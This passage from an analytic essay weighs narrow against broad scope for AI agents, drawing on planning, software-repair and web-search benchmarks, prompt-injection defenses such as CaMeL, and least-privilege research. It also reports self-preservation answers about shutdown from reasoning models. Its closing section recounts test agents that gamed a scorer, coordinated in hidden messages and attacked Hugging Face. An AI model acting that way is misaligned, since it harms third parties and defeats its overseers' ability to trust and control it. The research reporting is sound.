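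These searches stayed within their task. The programs returned functions and arrangements of points, and the searches needed nothing else. But restricting a search's scope doesn't ensure that a high score reflects what the developer intended. More computation doesn't help, because a search that tries more functions is more likely to find one that dips below zero between the test points. An agent with access to files and networks has more ways to raise its score, but it would have this problem even without that access.

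Improving the checker worked. Rounding to whole and half numbers ruled out approximate solutions in the matrix problem. Another problem was to find small sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for many prime numbers, but a good score on the primes tested did not prove that the program worked for the rest. Google's Deep Think system therefore derived a formula for the size of the sets, the researchers compared it with the actual sizes for several primes, and in one case AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

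### One policy for each planning domain

In automated planning, a program receives a starting situation, a list of actions and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A domain defines the actions and the kinds of objects, such as cars and a ferry, and each task in it specifies the particular cars and their destinations. A general planner accepts any domain. In the international competitions of 2000 and 2002, planners with hand-written knowledge of each domain did much better than general ones. Two of them, TLPlan and TALplanner, abandoned any line of search that broke a hand-written rule. But an expert had to write the rules for every domain.

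In October 2026, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write them instead, as they report in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*. For each domain, the model writes a policy, a short list of rules that choose objects and actions. Most are ordinary rules, which must lead to the goal whichever permitted option the planner takes. A "choose" rule marks a point where the planner may have to try several options and go back if one fails. In the puzzle Sokoban, for example, a legal push can leave a box stuck in a corner for good, so the planner must be able to undo the push.

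The learning loop has four parts.

1. One copy of the model, the generator, receives the description of the domain and the source code of the program that generates its tasks, and proposes a policy.
2. Ordinary software tests whether the policy must always come to an end. It then runs the policy on the training tasks and checks that every option allowed by an ordinary rule leads to the goal.
3. If a test fails, the generator receives the evidence, such as the steps that led to a dead end, and revises the policy.
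4. Another copy, the adversary, proposes settings for new tasks that might defeat the policy. A task joins the training set only if a separate planner can solve it and the policy can't, at least within its limits on time and memory.

The termination test looks for a quantity that some rule reduces and no rule increases. In peg solitaire, for example, every jump removes a peg and no move puts one back. Drexler and colleagues prove that a policy that passes the test always stops within a number of steps polynomial in the number of objects. The planner therefore only has to remember its current sequence of moves, whereas general planners store the states they have visited, which can grow exponentially in number.

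The search can still take a long time. If a line contains up to k real choices with up to B options each, there are at most 1 + B + B² + … + B^k sequences to try. When the loop checked one of the Sokoban policies, lines had at most seven real choices with at most seven options each, which gives a limit of 960,800 sequences. A policy without choose rules has only one sequence to try.

Drexler and colleagues compared the policies with three general planners on 900 tasks from the 2023 competition's learning track and 990 from the Autoscale collection. The planners had up to 30 minutes and 8,000 MiB of memory per task.

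| Tasks | Number | GPT-6 Astra's policies | Levitron | LAMA | BFWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no choose rules | 810 | 810 | 586 | 521 | 463 |
| Competition, Sokoban | 90 | 40 | 44 | 41 | 46 |
| Autoscale, no choose rules | 690 | 676 | 531 | 513 | 404 |
| Autoscale, choose rules | 300 | 183 | 237 | 193 | 201 |

The policies solved 850 and 859 tasks in total, while Levitron, the best of the three, solved 630 and 768. Most tasks took the policies less than a second and less than 100 MiB of memory. Almost all the training tasks had at most 65 objects, while the test tasks had up to 19,615. A typical policy without choose rules took one proposal and cost between $1.07 and $2.46 in model use. The 43 policies together cost about $330, and one version of Sokoban accounted for a fifth of that.

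The advantage disappeared in domains where the planner had to search. In the ten Autoscale domains with choose rules, the policies solved fewer tasks than any of the general planners, and only three of 30 in Sokoban. This is partly because every policy must provably finish in a polynomial number of steps, a requirement that is more limiting in harder domains. No such policy can solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where 20 discs take over a million moves, and none can solve all of Sokoban unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The software also proves a policy correct only on its training tasks.

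The general planners had no training on the domains and did not see the code that generated the tasks, so the comparison repeats the lesson of 2000 and 2002, except that a dollar or two of model use replaced the expert. Many of the domains are old and public, and GPT-6 Astra may have seen good strategies for them in training. There was no comparison with GPT-6 Astra planning each task itself. Drexler and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models did about as well as the best planners on similar tasks, so the results don't show that the narrow program beats the broad model. The narrow program may well be cheaper. If using a model cost ten cents per plan, a $2 policy would pay for itself after 20 tasks.

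### When more search helps elsewhere

Romera-Paredes and colleagues said that FunSearch works best with a fast checker, a score that shows how much better one candidate is than another, and a skeleton with one part to improve. Proving theorems didn't qualify, because a proof is either complete or not. (AlphaProof got round this by learning to estimate how many steps remain.)

In September 2026, *From Search to Research*, by Deng, Cai and colleagues, tested nine models on 50 tasks from finance, where scores are much noisier. In each task, an agent had to turn an idea from a research report on the Chinese stock market into a factor, a formula that ranks shares by expected return. The agent tested its formula on market data from 2013 to mid-2024 and revised it over ten rounds. A separate evaluator then scored the formula using data from the following two years, which the agent never saw. It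 measured risk-adjusted return, how consistently the formula ranked shares, and how faithful the formula was to the original idea.

Every model scored higher after ten rounds than after three. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 83.44 after ten rounds, more than the 75.45 that Claude Opus 5 reached after three, and cost 3.25 yuan per task compared with 53.03 for Claude Opus 5. Stronger models started with higher scores, but a model's strength was a poor predictor of how much it gained from further rounds. Several parallel searches did better than a single long one with the same number of rounds.

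Deng and colleagues argue that extra search is useful only if an agent can turn its results into better experiments. They also insist on data the agent hasn't seen, because an agent that tries many formulas on the same history tends to keep those that did well by chance, as in the noisy searches that Dalal and colleagues studied.

Their results suggest a further condition. Between the third and tenth rounds, eight of the nine models moved away from the idea they had been given. On a five-point scale, Claude Opus 5's fidelity fell from 4.04 to 3.70 while its returns on unseen data rose. (Another language model rated fidelity, in reasonable agreement with human experts.) Somebody who only wants to make money may not mind, but a researcher who wants to test the original idea ends up with good results for a different one. Holding back data protects against formulas that did well by chance but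 not against this drift, so a developer has to measure fidelity to the task separately and give it enough weight.

### A broad model at design time, a narrow program at run time

In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the work on planning policies, a broad model writes a narrow program. These programs are good evidence that a narrow scope doesn't have to reduce performance. The bin-packing rule can only choose bins, and a planning policy can only take actions from its domain's list, because the language of the rules can't add new ones. This meets the first of the two conditions for a fixed scope, a list whose entries can't produce new actions. A person can also read and test these programs before using them.

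AlphaEvolve's programs are a weaker case. They are ordinary code that could in principle open files or network connections, so their scope depends on the software that runs them. That software has to meet the second condition by providing a barrier that the program can't alter.

One objection is that the broad model still has to exist, and somebody has to run it safely. I think this is right, but how much it matters depends on what the model can do during design. In FunSearch, the model sees two short programs and returns a third. It has no tools and no memory of earlier calls, and its task ends after one function. A model in that position has far fewer opportunities to acquire resources or avoid shutdown than an agent with an internet connection. The code it writes is still a danger, because it runs on the developer's machines and could attack them or contain a hidden flaw that the checker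 misses. Running the code in a closed environment reduces the risk of an attack. Drexler and colleagues' method helps with hidden flaws because ordinary software produces its proofs, so nobody has to trust the model's own account of its policy, although the proofs cover only termination and the training tasks.

Developers can also use the same model in other ways. Someone who has GPT-6 Astra write planning rules can also give it a browser and access to a company's accounts. The narrow programs can even help make broad models stronger. At Google, AlphaEvolve found a faster way to train the language model it runs on.

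Competition will favour narrow programs for tasks that come up often and have a cheap, reliable checker, because running a short program costs almost nothing. Much paid work isn't like that. Repairing a company's software, for example, means reading unfamiliar code, running it and deciding what to try next. Nobody can write those decisions into a program beforehand, so the broad model is also needed at run time.

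## Software agents: fixed pipelines against free choice of actions

Developers have widened what a language model may do most openly in software repair. In 2024 they could lead a model through fixed steps or let it choose its own actions, and the fixed steps gave better results for the money. About a year later, models had improved so much that a simple loop and a command line were enough. Because a command line can start any program on the machine, the scope of the models' actions grew along with their freedom of method, which had not happened in the games or the contests.

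Most comparisons use SWE-bench, the benchmark whose Lite version Brown and colleagues used. A system has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the project's code, without seeing the tests the patch must pass. The full set has 2,294 problems, SWE-bench Lite has 300, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that people have checked.

### Free choice and fixed steps in 2024

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4 Turbo in a loop. At each turn, the model writes a thought and a command, the computer runs the command, and the model sees the result. SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench test set, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which retrieved relevant files and had a model write a patch in one go.

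Much of this gain depended on the interface. With only a Linux command line, the same model solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite, at an average of $1.46 per solved problem. SWE-agent added special commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and solved 18% at $1.67. The command line could already do everything these commands do, so the seven-point gain came from a better interface, not a wider scope. But a search command that showed matches one at a time lowered the rate to 12%, below the 15.7% reached with no search command, because the agent went through every match until it ran out of money or room in its prompt.

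Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software repair needed agents in the first place. Their system, Agentless, has three fixed phases.

1. Finding the fault. The model sees the names of the project's files and picks out suspicious ones, and a text-similarity search adds others. It then sees only the headings of the classes and functions in the top three files, chooses some of them, reads their code and names the lines to edit. Agentless repeats this last step four times.
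2. Writing a repair. For each of the four sets of lines, the model writes ten patches.
3. Testing. The model writes 40 tests that should reproduce the fault, and Agentless keeps the most common of those that do. It prefers patches that break the fewest existing tests and pass the new one, and submits the patch that occurs most often among them.

In Agentless, the model never decides what to do next and never runs anything itself. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70 each. SWE-agent solved between 18% and 23%, depending on the model, at $1.62 to $2.53 each. Eight commercial systems did better, the best solving 43%, but their developers had not published the code, and one was built on Agentless. The best openly published agent solved 92 problems, so Agentless's lead of four means little, and its low cost is better evidence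 in its favor.

Agentless also had an advantage unrelated to its fixed steps, because it used best-of-N sampling to choose among 40 patches, while SWE-agent submitted the result of one run. Agentless's checker was poor. It found a test that seemed to reproduce the fault for 213 of the problems, but only 94 of these tests passed on the project's real repair.

Xia and colleagues thought that agents failed because they had to make too many decisions. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns, and one mistake could mislead it in all the later ones. If an agent has a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable error in each of 35 turns, only 49% of runs avoid one. If a better model reduces that chance to 0.2%, 93% do. A pipeline with few decisions gains much less from the same improvement, so one would expect agents to overtake pipelines as models become more reliable.

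### When a command line became enough

In 2025 the SWE-agent team built mini-SWE-agent, a new harness that leaves out almost everything in the original. Its core is about 100 lines of code, and the model's only tool is a command line. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic reported 70% for the same model in an unpublished harness. With Gemini 3 Pro it reached 74%, according to the package description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. The SWE-bench website now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models because the harness adds so little of its own.

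The special commands and the fixed phases both restricted the agent's method, and they lost value as models improved, much as Sutton would predict. In 2024 an agent with a plain command line solved 39% fewer problems than one with the special commands. In 2025 the plain version solved about 7% fewer than Anthropic's own harness. These figures come from different problem sets and harnesses, so they show only roughly how fast the gap shrank.

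Fixed pipelines are still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that learned software repair in a simplified version of Agentless. Its developers chose the pipeline because the model could put more of its reasoning into the repair, and because reinforcement learning could train it directly to write good patches. A fair comparison would run the same current model in a pipeline and in a free loop, with the same budget for repeated attempts. None of these results comes from such a test, so the case for free choice rests on the high scores of agents.

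Moving to a command line also changed the agent's scope. A command line works like the "write and run a script" action in the sales forecast example, so the agent's scope now depends on which files, passwords and network connections the barrier around the machine lets it reach. An honest repair in the benchmark needs only the copy of the project. Internet access could even spoil the test, because the agent could look up the repairs that the projects' developers published long ago.

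Harnesses can still make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched it (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% in a harness with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context (the record of earlier steps it can see). That 37-point gap is larger than any gain from SWE-agent's commands. Managing context had already helped in 2024, when SWE-agent solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite with old results cut to a line each and 15% with the full history. Context management changes what the model remembers without giving it anything new to act on. Sutton expects this kind of human design to fade, and it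 may fade here too.

### The faults of SWE-bench

SWE-bench scores should be read with some caution. Xia and colleagues read through SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% of the bug reports contained the exact fix, 10% lacked information needed for a fix, and 5% suggested a wrong one. Brown and colleagues also found unreliable tests in the same set.

The human checks behind SWE-bench Verified removed only some of these faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Bad tests lower scores and memorised problems raise them, so it is unclear what a score of 74% means in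 absolute terms. Comparisons between harnesses that use the same model and problems are more reliable, because most of the faults affect both harnesses.

### Searching the web with two actions

Web research is one way to study how more computation can help an agent that has few actions. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) built agents that could only search the web and give an answer, and tested them on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. One question asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about other games in the series, such as which one first had a Chinese dub.

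The agents often stopped early, even when they had searches left. When Zeng and colleagues told the open model GLM-4.5 to keep looking after its first answer, its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, but pushing the model further eventually made it worse. Separate attempts helped more, raising the chance that at least one was right from 16% with a single attempt to 67% with 32.

As with mathematics problems, the agents then had to recognise the right answer. A majority vote among eight attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more searches and brought the figure to 40.8%. Zeng and colleagues instead had a copy of the same agent check each of the eight answers against the clues, which took about 100 extra searches and reached 45%. Checking took less work because GLM-4.5 needed about 75 searches to find an answer and only 18 to test one. With 100 questions,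 differences of five or ten points are close to noise, but a second model showed the same pattern. With more searching and checking, the best open system reached 69%.

All of these gains came from more searching and better checking with the same two actions. The agents could already read the whole public web, but they could change almost nothing on it. For research, then, a developer can give agents broad scope to read without letting them change things.

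Even reading carries risk, because a web page or an email can contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that follows them can do much more harm if it has access to a bank account than if it can only search and answer.

### What narrower permissions cost

The best evidence on what agents lose when their scope is limited comes from attempts to defend them against prompt injection. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts information from emails and web pages, so nothing an outsider writes can change the plan. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. If an attacker adds an address to a calendar invitation, for example,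 the software blocks the invitation because the attacker isn't allowed to see the event's details.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks in banking, messaging, travel and workplace software. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a success rate of 77% for CaMeL and 84% for the same kind of system without protection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks fell from 300 to none. Protection therefore lowered the success rate by seven points, or about one success in twelve. This loss is not fixed, since CaMeL's first version, in March 2025, solved 67% of the tasks.

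Some of the loss comes from missing information, which a developer can supply. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, points out that CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any result. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adapt to its format, but CaMeL needs a description of the format beforehand, and the tools in AgentDojo came without one. Adding the descriptions was necessary for a reasonable success rate, but it is a modest job, done once for each set of tools.

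Another part of the loss will remain. If a user asks an agent to do whatever their manager's latest message requests, the plan depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a 2025 paper in which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designs that restrict agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". They consider the gain in security worth the loss of usefulness.

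Developers can also find out which permissions a task needs. *PRISM* (2026) switches off an agent's tools, measures how the chance of success changes, and trains a model to predict whether a given subset of tools would be enough. Testing every subset is impractical, since even 20 tools have over a million subsets. On 325 tasks, PRISM cut the permissions attached to each role by 78.3%, and agents succeeded at 78.2% of the tasks. Unlike CaMeL's comparison, this success rate doesn't show how much performance the agents lost because of the restrictions.

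Agents sometimes use more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which a tool with lower privileges would have been enough. Six of the eleven agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. In such cases, the stronger tool could in principle be removed without any loss. Developers can also instruct agents to use less power. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), one set of instructions tells the agent to prefer the weakest tool that will do, and to retry at the same level before moving to a stronger one. However, most work on this problem enforces limits from outside the model, according to the survey in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

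These measurements suggest that narrowing an agent's scope moderately reduces its performance, at least on short office tasks that a user can describe in advance. The loss could well be larger for work that lasts days, where the agent learns what it needs as it goes along. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed way to judge such limits. They usually count the attacks a limit prevents, but should also count the legitimate actions it blocks.

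### Why agents might beat tools

A developer might try to avoid all this by not building agents. The best-known case for this came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who distinguished agents from tools. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. Since calculating an action is separate from carrying it out, he thought programmers could always choose to build the tool.

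In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern argues that competition would defeat this plan in two ways. The first is economic. Agents save the time of the person who would otherwise approve each step. If human checking takes up half the time of every trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions. People also become a source of errors. In chess played by teams of people and programs, losses by about 2007 were increasingly due to human mistakes, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. Customers also prefer results to advice, such as reaching a destination rather than getting good directions.

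This argument is convincing about approval, but it has little to do with scope. A self-driving car does what Gwern's customer wants, without asking anyone to approve each turn of the wheel, and its actions are still steering, braking and accelerating. A trading program that runs without supervision can have a fixed list of markets and a spending limit. Removing human supervision makes mistakes harder to catch, which is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't require the system to act outside its task.

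Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to compute. An agent can decide which parts of its input to attend to, how long to think, which examples to learn from, and when to look something up. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always act as a tool by declining to take actions.

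Most of the choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computation. Reasoning models are evidence for his view, since they gain a great deal from deciding how long to think, but DeepSeek's R1 did so without any access to the world outside its own text. The proof also covers wider scope, but only on the condition, which Gwern states, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. SWE-agent didn't meet this condition in 2024, when it did worse with an extra search command than without one. Better models come closer to meeting it. Even then, the proof shows only that a wider choice of actions can't lower the best achievable score, not how much it raises that score. It also assumes that the score measures what the user wants. If an agent can raise its score by switching off a deadline, it counts as better for doing so, even if the user wanted the deadline kept.

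AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most powerful of them. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might only arrange for people to keep consulting the tool and following its recommendations.

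One commenter replied that Google Maps, when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that telling a system to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Each is right about a different kind of system. Google Maps can only propose routes, so its plan space contains no plan that changes Google Maps. A planner that may propose anything its owner could do has such plans in its plan space, whether or not it can carry them out. Armstrong's argument is therefore more about scope than about the difference between tools and agents. A tool that can propose any plan to a person who will probably follow it could be more dangerous than an agent that can only book train tickets.

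### Prediction, services and the cost of widening

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputes the claim that agents will be more intelligent. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks a system like GPT-4 gets most of its intelligence from training to predict the next word in a fixed body of text, which he estimates took 99.9% of the computation. A system can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. In his view, an agent is a large predictor with a small addition that lets it act.

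Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training. If Ord is right that it used as much computation as the rest of training for Grok 4 in 2025, then the 99.9% figure no longer describes the leading models. Barak's argument still holds in that one large model can serve many purposes, which complicates safety. A developer can keep a model within a narrow scope without making it less intelligent, but anybody else with the same model can widen the scope with little effort, by adding 100 lines of code and a command line.

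In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler described how an economy could run on AI without any all-purpose agent. He described advanced AI as many services, each with a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and a third might develop new services. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could do, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

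Some of the evidence fits Drexler's model. Zeng and colleagues gained more from a separate checker with a narrow job than from more search, and FunSearch's language model wrote one function at a time. Software repair fits less well. Agentless divided the work into three services in a fixed order, but as models improved, developers switched to a single loop in which the model chooses each next step. A division of labour designed in advance restricts the method, so it is open to Sutton's objection. Drexler's limits on each service's budget and reach restrict its scope, and they can remain when the order of the steps is free. For example, mini-SWE-agent could run inside a sealed copy of a project with a spending limit, which would make it a service in Drexler's sense.

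### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, tried to put a number on the choice between tools and agents. He is a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, and he compared two extreme futures with a model of economic growth. In Tool World, AI never does a job by itself, though it makes human researchers more productive. Output is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α),

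where K is the stock of capital, A the level of technology, H the number of human workers, and α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, the weight of capital. In Agent World, AI agents can replace people in any job, and the formula becomes

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α),

where N is the number of agents and ω the number of human workers that each of them is worth. If there are as many agents as people, and each is worth one person, the labour in the formula doubles and output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%. Agents also do research, which raises A. Their number grows with investment in computing hardware, and from some year between 2026 and 2030 it can grow faster still as hardware gets cheaper.

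Many of the inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with values drawn from wide ranges. Growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A minority of runs with explosive growth probably raised that average a lot. Compounding the two average rates over 20 years gives a ratio of only about 2.1, and the median rates of 4.6% and 2.0% give about 1.7.

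Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the size of the human population. He also assumes that agents are safe, that the transition causes no disruption, and that agents can fully replace people. Studies of present systems suggest that AI and people often complement each other instead, which would narrow the gap between the two worlds. Even on his assumptions, Tool World would be the better choice through 2045 if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output.

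The model has no variable for scope. It counts an agent as a worker if the agent does a worker's job, and most human workers do their jobs with limited authority. An accountant, for example, can't spend the company's money on whatever seems useful. Lowering ω gives a rough estimate of the effect of limiting what agents may do. If narrow permissions reduce each agent's useful work by 8%, which is about what CaMeL lost on AgentDojo, output in the example with equal numbers of people and agents rises by 53% instead of 57%. One office benchmark is weak evidence about a whole economy, and in the full model the loss would compound through research. Still, most of the gain in the formula comes from agents doing jobs at all, and only a small part would depend on what they could access beyond what those jobs require.

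Research is the most likely exception. In Sytsma's simulations, growth rises sharply only when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and economies where their share is between 10% and 50% gain little. If that is right, a company or country that keeps people in charge of half its research gives up most of the benefit. The takeoff in his model also represents agents building or improving further AI. Obtaining more computing power is part of that work, so the boundary between the task and the resources is hardest to draw there.

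### Tomorrow's task

Using the same agent for one task after another creates a more ordinary pressure towards wide scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent summarising the open issues in one software project. The agent needs two read-only tools, and a password limited to reading that project would protect the user against a real attack. But the next request is to repair a failing build, which means changing code, and the one after that may concern another project.

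A user can issue a new password for each request, or issue a broad one once and forget about it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that the flexibility that makes agents valuable tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. Convenience explains this without Gwern's argument or Sutton's. An agent summarising issues then has permission to write code, which it doesn't need for the summary.

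Several groups are trying to make narrow permissions as convenient as broad ones. AgenTRIM filters the tools an agent can see at each step. PAuth works out the permissions for a task from the user's own words, though those words can be ambiguous, and an attacker who can alter the request can ask for more than the user intended. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains the model to finish its task and penalises it only for using more authority than the task needs. If such methods work, an agent's scope could change with each request, and users would have less reason to leave broad permissions in place.

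## Agents that went outside their assigned task

A chess program cannot leave its task because it can only make legal moves, but an agent with a command line may be able to. What the agent does therefore depends on the barrier around it and on which plans it rejects. Two related studies have examined whether longer reasoning changes how models behave, mostly by asking the models questions. Then, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

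### Longer reasoning and answers about shutdown

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they think for longer. They tested nine models and varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked for a given amount of reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens, or used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. In the second, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

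Accuracy on standard arithmetic problems held up however long the models reasoned, but on problems designed to mislead, it fell as reasoning grew longer. In one of these, the model had to count an apple and an orange despite irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all such questions right without reasoning and 85–90% with long reasoning. With five distractions in the question, DeepSeek's R1 got about 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. A few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

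Gema and colleagues tested models on 15 sets of human-written questions from earlier research on AI risk. A typical question in the Survival Instinct set tells the model that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and asks whether it is okay with that. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at 71–72% for R1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 usually denied having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it discussed its continued operation in terms of usefulness. With 16,384 tokens, it expressed reluctance and concern, though it often questioned whether these were genuine or simulated.

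This is weak evidence about what an agent would do. Gema and colleagues focused on the shutdown questions because the trend there was the clearest. Most combinations of model and question set showed flat or noisy trends, and there were 135 combinations if all nine models answered all 15 sets. The model also had no way to avoid shutdown, and the answers they discuss reflect on feelings but include no plan for staying switched on. The result supports their advice to test models at long reasoning lengths as well as short ones, since a test with only short reasoning would have put Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance of shutdown 13 points higher.

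The effect of longer reasoning varies between models and seems to depend partly on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound recordings. After standard reinforcement learning, reasoning for longer did not clearly help them. When the developers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length up to a peak of 77.1%. The experiment measured only accuracy, and nobody appears to have repeated it for answers about shutdown.

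### Consistent errors and random errors

A model that objects to shutdown in some answers and accepts it in others is less worrying than one that protects itself every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference for errors in general. They split a model's error on a question into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

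Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. A system that consistently pursued a wrong goal would resemble the model that always answers 13.

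Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions of the kind used in the earlier study. In every setting, errors were more random on the problems that took the models longer. Harder problems take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more random.

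Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and, for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence. A long chain of thought is probably often a sign that the model has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget lets it notice and backtrack. Averaging several answers helped more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. If bias² is 1 and variance is 8, averaging eight answers reduces the error from 9 to 2. An agent usually can't do this with its actions, because many of them can't be undone.

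Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among the Qwen3 models, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that finds the lowest point of a simple function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

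Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results support this only in part. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise because bias has shrunk faster than variance, and it doesn't measure how often models misbehave. If one run in 1,000 randomly strays outside its task, 50,000 runs will include about 50 that do. The tasks they studied also had clear right answers, and in their judgement the training objective had no serious fault. They warn that where the objective is badly specified, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. Six months later, OpenAI ran a test in which many agents had a badly specified objective, because no permitted action could complete their task.

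### The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so that it could design suitable safeguards. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents, except for limited access to install software.

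The benchmark's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks an agent can't get the flag by exploiting the specified weakness, so an honest attempt is bound to fail.

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It later let three outside investigators examine the records for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*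 (2026) describes the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the flag that would earn a pass on any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

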